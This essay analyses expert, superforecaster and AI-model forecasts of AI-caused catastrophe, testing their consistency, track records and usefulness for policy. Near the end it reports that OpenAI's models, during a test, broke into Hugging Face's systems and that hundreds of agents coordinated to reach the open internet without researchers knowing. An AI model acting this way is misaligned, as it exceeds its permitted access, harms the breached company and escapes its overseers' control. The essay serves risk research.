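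### What the experts answered

LEAP's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI under slow and under rapid AI progress. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' estimates made without assuming a particular rate of progress.

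| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No assumption | Rapid divided by slow | Rapid minus slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 5 | 8 points |

FRI describes the risk under rapid progress as roughly five times the risk under slow progress. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. A plausible reason is that an AI that only assists people is unlikely to kill 800 million of them within five years. However, the 2030 ratio depends on an estimate below one in a thousand, and people find such small probabilities the hardest to judge.

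An earlier FRI project found a similar ratio for a smaller disaster. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when they assumed that language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

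Surprisingly, the ratio is as high for 2100 as for 2050. If slow progress before 2030 only delayed dangerous AI by ten or twenty years, the two scenarios should carry similar risks by 2100. The experts may see slow progress as a sign of a lasting obstacle, or they may expect society to use the extra time well. Their written reasons support the second explanation, since both optimists and pessimists said that fast progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. But the medians for both years are all round numbers (1%, 2%, 5% and 10%), so the constant ratio could be partly a coincidence.

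When typical LEAP experts assume rapid progress, their estimates are close to those that typical AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament without that assumption, which were 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The way FRI recruited the two groups may explain why the tournament's experts were already more worried, because many of them worked on existential risk before the tournament.

FRI also asked about catastrophes from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert estimate was 15% by 2100, and the median share of that risk attributed to AI was about two-thirds. Under slow progress, the share was roughly 30%. With no assumption about progress, the medians were 10% for any cause and 5% for AI. Subtracting the risk from AI leaves about five percentage points for other causes, both under rapid progress and with no assumption. Faster progress therefore seems to add risk from AI without much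 changing the risk from other causes. However, respondents differed in how they separated AI risk from other risks. Some thought AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others regarded the main non-AI dangers as separate.

The published comparison of experts with superforecasters and the public concerns a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. In 2022, superforecasters were much less worried than experts about an AI catastrophe, but they gave the higher figure for this smaller event. Experts thought it about thirty times as likely as a catastrophe in which AI kills a tenth of humanity. Some forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules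 before AI could kill that many people.

The same panel expects rapid progress to bring large benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted that American life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 years under rapid progress and 85 under slow progress. This is consistent with a 10% risk of catastrophe, because a median forecast describes the middle of the range of possible futures, which a one-in-ten chance of disaster barely shifts.

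### Do the three sets of forecasts fit together?

By the law of total probability, a forecaster's estimate with no assumption is a weighted average of the estimates under each scenario. Suppose that slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and call the probability of rapid progress w. Then

P(U) = (1 − w) × P(U|slow) + w × P(U|rapid)

where U is a global catastrophe caused by AI. Rearranging gives

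w = [P(U) − P(U|slow)] / [P(U|rapid) − P(U|slow)]

For 2050 this is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 25%. The same calculation gives 24% for 2030 and 38% for 2100. The three answers should be equal, because w is the probability of rapid progress by 2030, which doesn't depend on the deadline for the catastrophe.

Rounding could explain some of the difference. If the 2% for 2050 was rounded from a value between 1.5% and 2.5%, w could be anywhere from 12.5% to 37.5%.

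The two-scenario formula also leaves out moderate progress. A world with moderately capable AI in 2030 might be almost as safe as the slow world until 2050 but far more dangerous by 2100, after its AI has had seventy years to improve. The formula attributes all of that extra danger to rapid progress, which makes w too large. So if moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, the true probability of rapid progress is at most 24%, the lowest of the three answers.

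In LEAP's first survey, in 2025, the average expert gave 23% to the rapid scenario, just below the limit, and 28% to the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. But the experts were forecasting what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, which is not the same as the scenario's probability. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23%, even though they were also certain that most of the panel would not choose it.

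*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, run between October 2025 and February 2026, that used nearly identical scenarios and treated the answers as probabilities. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14.0% chance, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. Among AI experts from industry and policy, the middle half of the answers lay between 5% and 20%.

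Later answers from the LEAP panel also point to a figure below 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such AI existed, and a 25% chance that, if it did arrive, it would do so by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039. The rapid scenario requires comparable abilities nine years earlier, plus very good robots. However, the experts may still call a world "rapid" if it doesn't fully match that description but matches the other two scenarios even less.

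With weights for all three scenarios, we can calculate what the experts would need to believe about moderate progress for their medians to agree. The next table shows the results using LEAP's 2025 figures and using the economists' average answers, which were 38.6% for slow progress, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid.

| Deadline | Implied risk under moderate progress, LEAP's weights | Implied risk under moderate progress, economists' weights |
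|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.10% | 0.27% |
| 2050 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 2100 | 4.4% | 6.0% |

All six results lie between the experts' estimates for slow and rapid progress, so the published forecasts could all be consistent. This is a weak test, because two quite different sets of weights pass it.

Medians also make the test unreliable. Suppose that three people each give rapid progress a 50% chance and slow progress the other 50%:

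| | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Second person | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Third person | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Median | 1% | 2% | 1% |

Each person's answers are consistent, but putting the medians into the formula gives w = 0, which would mean the group thought rapid progress was impossible. The only reliable way to check consistency is to compare each person's own answers. In the economic survey, Karger and colleagues did this and invited people whose forecasts conflicted to revise them. The revisions changed the group results only slightly.

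If the medians are roughly right, the rapid scenario contributes a disproportionate share of the risk. With LEAP's weights, it has a 23% chance but contributes 1.15 of the 2 percentage points of risk by 2050, and 2.3 of the 5 points by 2100. Ruling out slow progress would raise the total only from 2% to about 2.4% by 2050, and from 5% to about 6.2% by 2100. Learning that progress had been rapid would double the estimate for 2100.

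On these figures, learning which scenario came true would provide about 4% of the maximum value of information about the risk by 2100. In FRI's conditional trees study, the average for single events resolving by 2030 was 0.63% of the maximum, based on the experts' forecasts. The comparison is loose, because those experts were a different group and were forecasting extinction, but it suggests that the general pace of AI progress is more informative than a typical single warning sign.

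Even if forecasters agreed about the pace of AI progress, they would probably still disagree about the risk. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected very capable AI to have different effects, and less because they expected it at different times. Their study didn't cover catastrophes, but the two camps in FRI's 2023 project similarly agreed about how capable AI would be by 2100 but not about the danger.

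### Forecasts from AI models

In September 2026, FRI began publishing AI models' forecasts of the same kind of catastrophe. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI ability into one number. Only one model from each family can be included. At launch, the four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

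The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) runs every week. Each model searches the web, then submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. AIRO then reports the median, which for four models is the average of the middle two.

| Outcome | Forecaster | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | AI models | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
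| | LEAP experts | – | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Global catastrophe from any cause | AI models | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| | LEAP experts | – | – | 4.2% | 10% |

The models' estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is three times the experts', and this difference accounts for four of the 4.3 percentage points between their totals for 2050. The models' estimates with no assumption about progress are higher than the experts' estimates under rapid progress, for both 2050 and 2100.

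The models' estimates for all three deadlines from 2030 onwards are also very close to the AI experts' answers in the 2022 tournament (0.35%, 5% and 12%). The models may have reached similar answers by their own reasoning, but they search the web, where the experts' figures are published, and may have used those figures as a starting point. We therefore can't treat the match as independent support for the experts' estimates.

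The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two average 6% and neither is above 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the forecasts were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5's was far below them. The four models come from only two companies, and models from the same company probably share much of their training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated forecasters.

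The median can also change quickly. FRI collected the figures in the table on 10 September. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), a column first published on 23 September, gave the models' estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050 as less than 5%, with the estimate for any cause still at 8.5%. Because there are only four models, a change in one model's answer can shift the median by a percentage point, so a fall of that size within two weeks could just as easily be noise as a response to news.

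To test the effect of faster progress, AIRO has each model forecast the best ECI score that any AI will have reached in six months. The model then assumes that the score will be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, a level with a one-in-four chance of being exceeded according to that forecast. In September the median forecast of the score for March 2027 was 176. Assuming the 75th-percentile score multiplied the estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by 1.42, which would take it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

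This increase is much smaller than LEAP's twelvefold difference for 2030, mainly because LEAP compares rapid progress with slow progress over several years, while AIRO compares a moderately good half-year with no assumption. The closest equivalent in LEAP is the rise from 0.3% with no assumption to 1% under rapid progress, a factor of 3.3.

Forecasts can also be conditional on policies. FRI's launch paper for AIRO includes forecasts under several policy scenarios, which FRI calls preliminary. Saeri and colleagues had already asked human experts about the risks with and without further efforts to reduce them.

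### Can the models handle "if"?

FRI takes the models seriously mainly because of their record on ordinary questions. In July 2026, one model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting ability. FRI can also ask models hundreds of questions, covering many deadlines and death tolls, and repeat the exercise every week. It says only that the test results give "some basis" for trusting the models, and it describes automated forecasts as a supplement to human ones.

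The evidence is less encouraging for conditional questions, which require a separate skill. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes conversations with FRI staff in autumn 2026. About a year earlier, FRI had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the idea. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters, and they were preparing a better test.

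The staff also discussed prompting a model to adopt the views of people who expect very fast AI progress. They said this doesn't work because the model raises its estimates for everything related to AI without working out what follows from those views. The 1.42-fold increase might have a similar cause, since a model could raise its estimate simply because a higher score sounds more dangerous. If so, the size of the increase would be very weak evidence of how capability affects risk.

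For events smaller than a global catastrophe, AIRO counts illness and economic damage as well as deaths. One of its thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so a costly cyberattack that killed nobody could reach it.

### Why the gap is not the effect of speed

LEAP's experts estimated the risk of catastrophe in worlds where AI progress *turns out* to be slow or rapid, and such worlds may differ in many other ways. Their figures therefore don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths.

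The panel's cybercrime forecasts show that a scenario for 2030 can also imply things about earlier years. The median expert expected Americans to report losses of $25 billion to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. Since AI's capabilities in 2030 can't cause thefts in 2026, the experts presumably used the scenario as evidence about the years before it, reasoning that if AI is going to be extremely capable in 2030, it is probably already improving quickly in 2026.

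In their economic survey, Karger and colleagues compare economists' forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios and attribute the loss of around 10 million American jobs by 2050 to AI. They warn that worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in more than AI's abilities, so the figure does not isolate the effect of those abilities.

A third factor could produce a fivefold gap even if speed itself only doubled the risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a reckless race between countries to build powerful AI. In a race, progress has a 70% chance of being rapid, and otherwise it has a 10% chance. In all other cases it is slow. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is as follows:

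| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless race | 6.2% | 12.4% |
| No race | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Rapid progress doubles the risk in both rows, but a race also occurs in three-quarters of the rapid worlds and only one-eighth of the slow ones. Averaging over worlds with and without a race gives a risk of 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress, which match the medians that LEAP's experts gave. In this example, a government that slowed AI down without ending the race would halve the risk rather than cut it by four-fifths, from 10% to 2%.

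The bias can also make the gap between the scenarios understate the benefit of slowing down in a peaceful world. Progress might be slow because a terrible accident had frightened governments into stopping it, or because a war had destroyed the factories that make computer chips. Including such dangerous worlds would raise the risk estimate for the slow scenario. The experts do argue that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, which is a causal claim, but nobody asked them how much of the gap they would attribute to it.

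The scenarios also leave out details that may matter more than the speed of progress. Harford retells a story from a book on scenario planning about a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. LEAP's rapid scenario specifies how well AI can write software and wash dishes, but not whether one company controls it or thousands do, so two experts who both assume rapid progress may be picturing very different worlds.

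Fixing more of these details can bring forecasters closer to a causal answer. Astral Codex Ten suggests splitting a forecast by every factor that might matter, such as whether there is a race or a war, and then changing only the one of interest. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but not for an AI model. FRI is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test whether models can distinguish the two kinds of forecast. Researchers can reload a saved game, change only one thing and replay it many times to measure the true effect of the change, then compare that effect with the models' predictions.

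## Does short-run accuracy show whose long-run estimate to trust?

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, but participants in the 2022 tournament also made short-run forecasts whose outcomes we now know. If the most accurate participants had mostly been worried about extinction, or mostly unworried, that would be some reason to prefer their view of the risk. FRI looked for such a pattern in September 2025 and didn't find one.

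### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172 (apparently counting each deadline as a separate question), that had resolved by mid-2025. The resolved questions concerned biological and nuclear weapons, clean energy and AI. FRI compared the superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could easily explain the difference.

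The test can detect large differences in skill or effort. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Even for the participants' pooled median, which was much more accurate than a typical individual, there was only weak evidence that it beat the first rule and none that it beat the second.

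These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The "no change" rule would always put the probability of extinction at zero, and it would have a perfect record for as long as people survived.

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened. The first three rows are standard tests of AI models, covering competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and comprehension of long texts.

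| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results all depended on how quickly language models improved, so a forecaster who was wrong about that would probably have been wrong on all four. The results are therefore closer to a single observation, which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by between two and four to one. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

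The experts' higher expectations of technology made their climate forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Expecting faster progress had helped the experts on AI, which may partly explain why the two groups' overall scores were so similar.

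The AI results are a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the superforecasters did in 2022, but a weaker reason to accept the experts' 3% probability of extinction from AI. In FRI's 2023 project, the two camps agreed that AI would very probably be powerful by 2100 but still disagreed about the danger. Faster progress might raise the risk, as the LEAP experts believe, but we can't tell by how much from a result like a mathematics medal.

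FRI also sorted the participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This counts against a strong relationship but not a weak one, because with at most 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 would be hard to tell from chance. Accuracy on 38 questions is also only a rough measure of each person's skill, which would make any real relationship look weaker than it is.

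### Why rare events are different

Even a perfect measure of short-run skill would depend mostly on questions about common events. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and another at 0.38%, the medians of the two groups. If humanity survives, their Brier penalties are 0.0018 and 0.00003. Suppose the first also gives the eventual winner of an election a 60% chance, and the second gives 70%. Their penalties are 0.32 and 0.18. The gap on the election is about 80 times as large as the gap on extinction, so their ranking will depend almost entirely on the election. A forecaster could overstate every one-in-a-thousand risk tenfold and still rank near the top.

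A test made up only of rare events would avoid this problem, but it would need many cases. Suppose a certain kind of accident could have happened in each of 500 independent cases but never did. If the true rate were 1%, there would be no accidents about 0.7% of the time (0.99 to the power of 500). If the rate were 0.1%, there would be none about 61% of the time. The record would therefore favour the lower rate by about 92 to 1.

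Nobody has 500 comparable cases for testing forecasts of extinction. There is only one human species, and successive years of AI development are neither independent nor alike, because the systems keep changing. Humanity's survival until 2100 would provide one case. The next table shows how much that survival should change the mind of someone who initially gave each side a 50% chance of being right.

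| Estimates of the risk by 2100 | Higher | Lower | Confidence in the lower estimate if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, 2022 experts and superforecasters | 3% | 0.38% | 50.7% |
| Extinction from any cause, the same groups | 6% | 1% | 51.3% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, the two camps of 2023 | 20% | 0.12% | 55.5% |

An observer would have to watch about 113 independent worlds reach 2100 without an extinction before the evidence favoured the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by 20 to 1. Even the small changes in the table are open to dispute, because nobody could have survived an extinction to record it.

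*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast, these probabilities don't come from a validated model or method. The essay doesn't reject forecasting in general, and one of its authors advises LEAP. FRI's scoring supports the distinction between existential risk estimates and other forecasts. Researchers can check predictions about hydrogen prices or mathematics competitions, but the results give them no way to judge forecasts of extinction.

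Forecasting smaller disasters provides more cases. Harford sees this as an advantage of FRI's automated forecasts, which start at around a thousand deaths, because people can observe disasters of that size and may learn something about larger ones. But a forecaster might correctly predict how many AI accidents will kill a thousand people and still be badly wrong about how likely one is to kill a billion.

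Another approach is to test the theories behind the estimates. In one such theory, AI takes over AI research, its abilities surge, and a range of dangers follows. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that helps to track this theory. Yearly forecasts can test the theory's early steps long before anyone can test its conclusion. But a sceptic could accept that the surge had happened and still doubt that it would lead to extinction.

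More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and some will be more useful than others for comparing the groups. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one. On another question, both groups expected around two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each, so the result will show how accurate they were but probably not which group to trust.

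### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Reciprocal scoring replaces the unknown outcome with other people's forecasts. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them at random into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

The method relies on each forecaster expecting the others to look for the truth. If they do, the best way to predict their answer is to do the same. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a *Schelling point*, a choice people can settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

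But forecasters rewarded for agreeing can coordinate on more than one answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all write zero without thinking, copy 100 million from a quick search, or do serious research and arrive at 500 million. In each case nobody gains by changing their answer alone, so all three could win without doing serious research. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the research, they can win only by doing it too.

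This solution assumes that careful research leads everyone to the same answer. That assumption may be reasonable for next month's oil price, but it fails for extinction from AI. The two camps in the 2023 project spent weeks on the question and ended at 20% and 0.12%.

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which a forecaster cares about the truth, with weight α, and about matching the others, with weight π. Setting the derivative of her payoff to zero gives her best report:

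(α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects from others) / (α + π)

If the forecaster expects the other forecasters' research to point to the same answer as hers, she reports what she believes. But suppose she believes the risk is 5%, expects the others to average 0.5%, and cares nine times as much about matching them as about being right. Her best report is then 0.95%. Raising the prize for matching encourages her to work harder, but it also pulls her answer towards the majority's. FRI's tournament partly avoided this by asking people for their own estimates separately from their predictions of others' estimates.

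Karger and colleagues recognise the danger that people will adjust for others' biases, and recommend using forecasters whose records give nobody a reason to suspect any. They discuss three other weaknesses:

- Someone with private information may leave it out because the other team won't have it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it.
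- People may be lazy, so organisers can require visible contributions and have judges rate the written reasoning.
- Friends on opposite teams may agree on answers in advance. Anonymity makes this harder, as does having more than two teams.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues ran an experiment in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online. The participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three kinds of prize. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. In the table, a lower score is better, and zero is the average for people whose prize didn't depend on accuracy.

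| What earned the prize | People | Median score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the real outcome | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Matching the superforecasters' forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Luck | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Matching the real outcome (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

Rewarding people for matching the superforecasters worked about as well as rewarding them for being right, and both worked better than a lottery. On a second measure, which also counted how well people judged their own uncertainty, the group rewarded for matching did slightly worse than the group rewarded for being right (−0.51 against −0.61, where lower is better; p = .03).

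This is good evidence for short-run questions, but the experiment had an advantage that the tournament's extinction questions lacked. Its participants were predicting the answers of superforecasters who could win money for matching real events a few weeks later. In the tournament, participants predicted other people's beliefs about extinction, and nobody stood to gain if those beliefs were accurate. Plenty of public data was also available for the 2021 questions, so people working separately could easily reach similar answers.

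In a second study, which came closer to the intended use, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of American COVID-19 deaths under eleven policies and two combinations of policies. Karger and colleagues report that the teams converged on recommendations that still looked sensible in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government never adopted, so the study could not measure accuracy directly.

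In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues call measures like this a "silver standard", compared with the gold standard of checking real outcomes. They would trust one only where it demonstrably reduces random variation or bias, or helps predict something observable.

### Are people who understand others less worried?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who predicted others' answers well (those with high "intersubjective accuracy") gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This finding is appealing because it seems to identify good judges without waiting for 2100, since someone who can predict what both sides will say has probably understood both sides' arguments.

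People may also score well on this measure just because they hold the majority view. Suppose five people put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 5% and 30%, and each assumes that everyone else would give the same estimate as they did. The median is 0.5%, so the three least worried people miss it by less than half a percentage point, while the most worried misses by 29.5 points. The least worried seem to be the best judges, though none of the five has shown any insight into other people or AI. In a group whose answers were 1%, 20%, 30%, 35% and 40%, the same assumption would make the least worried person the least accurate.

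Some of the tournament's results fit this explanation. Karger and colleagues found that the people most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it, as they would if they assumed others agreed with them. The explanation fits the AI experts less well. The five who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave a median of 0.24%, far below their group's 3%, so they weren't just repeating the usual view in their field. But the measure also covered how well they predicted the superforecasters' forecasts, which had a median of 0.38%, and five people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

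The 2021 experiment showed that rewarding people for predicting a skilled panel makes their forecasts more accurate on average, but this doesn't show that the individuals who are best at predicting others are also best at predicting the world. Karger and colleagues said in 2022 that the two kinds of score are highly correlated in the short run. In the tournament, however, lower estimates of risk were linked to intersubjective accuracy and not to accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, although we would expect a link to both if they measured the same skill. The short-run scores may be too noisy to show the link, or intersubjective accuracy may partly measure how well someone knows the majority's opinion.

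Astral Codex Ten is less worried about the missing incentives, arguing that at some point we have to trust reasonable people with good track records to be honest and clever. This is a fair defence of the superforecasters' sincerity, but it is less help in choosing between them and the experts, who were just as accurate on the resolved questions.

### Do forecasters change their minds as they said they would?

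A forecaster's conditional forecasts can be tested before 2100 even if their estimate of extinction can't. If someone said that an event would double their estimate and the event happens, researchers can ask for their estimate again and see whether it has doubled. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this when their questions begin to resolve in 2030.

In one small repeat survey, two of seven superforecasters raised their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI about fourfold between July 2023 and early 2024, while the other five didn't change theirs.

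The laws of probability allow two fourfold increases in such a short time, so the increases don't prove that the first estimates were careless. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can consistently give up to a 25% chance that it will rise to 0.4%. Seven such people could therefore expect as many as 1.75 fourfold increases between them, so two is not alarming.

The lack of any decreases is harder to judge. Someone who estimates the risk at 0.1% and sees a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 0.4% should lower it to 0.067% if the bad news doesn't arrive. Many people would still round that to 0.1%, so the five who reported no change may have been consistent.

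The increases don't match the conditional forecasts very well. In the 2023 survey, a typical superforecaster said that any one of the events listed for 2030 would raise their estimate by at most half. Two of the seven then quadrupled their estimates while the questions about a mass lockout, a million deaths and a power-seeking AI were all still open. Recent events may have caused the increases, in which case the survey's list left out something important to these two people. Or they may have raised their estimates because they thought through the scenarios, which would mean that their original estimates weren't settled, since the exercise taught them nothing new about the world.

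Larger surveys have also recorded increases, but they can't show whether individuals changed their estimates as they had said they would. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median probability of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. AI Impacts had invited everyone who published at six leading venues in 2023, and about a tenth replied, so the change may partly reflect who answered. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so a few people choosing a lower number could have pulled the median below 10%. The mean rose by at most about four points, to 18.3%.

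LEAP is better suited to tracking individuals because it surveys the same panel repeatedly. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute for the first time repeated a question from the panel's original survey. Shortly afterwards, the panel gave its forecasts of catastrophe in a survey that closed on 10 June.

During a test the following month, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, says that OpenAI's researchers didn't know about the break-in at the time, and that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. The article came after these disclosures but still relied on a late-spring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) as the best available attempt to measure the risk. The survey can't show how the experts reacted to the break-in. FRI's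 automated forecasts can't provide a comparison either, because FRI didn't launch them until September.

The break-in resembles one of the events in the 2023 survey, in which developers try to disable or destroy an AI system costing over $5 million after it seeks power. The question's examples of power-seeking include hacking and infiltrating important systems, but the break-in would count only if OpenAI also tried to disable or destroy the system in response. In 2023, the superforecasters said that such an event would multiply their estimates of extinction by 2.4 on average, and the experts said 1.4. If the break-in qualifies, FRI could test those answers by asking the same people again, decades before the question's 2050 deadline.

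## Should these probabilities guide policy?

A government deciding whether to restrict AI can't wait until 2100 to learn which estimate was right. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that it should disregard all the estimates. They object to basing public policy on forecasts of extinction, but not to making such forecasts as an academic exercise or to companies using them privately. They reissued the essay in 2026 because they thought the newer figures were no more rigorous.

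### Three grounds for a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. The first is to cite past frequencies. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers they choose for comparison. Political forecasters have a harder job, but in 2015 a forecaster estimating whether Greece would leave the euro could at least look at other countries' withdrawals from international agreements. People have compared extinction through AI to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

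The second way is to use a theory that has passed tests. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's agriculture. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers extrapolating from deaths caused by AI in a similar way. There have been too few for a reliable trend line, and any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people fear. This is a problem for Harford, who hopes that we can learn something about the largest AI disasters from smaller ones.

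The remaining basis for these probabilities is the forecasters' judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found much the same speculation about superintelligent machines that anyone might offer. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the forecasters had no special knowledge. This goes slightly too far, since the AI experts predicted the speed of AI progress better than the superforecasters did. But estimating the risk of extinction requires more than knowing how quickly AI will improve.

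### Can a good record hide a bad estimate?

Errors about rare events barely affect a forecaster's short-run record. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the same chance of a better Brier score.

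The totals are this large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a probability below 1%. About 100,000 questions, roughly 1,000 of them on such rare events, would then be enough under either rule. Researchers might be able to gather that many questions about bankruptcies or floods, but not about extinction, so the conclusion still holds.

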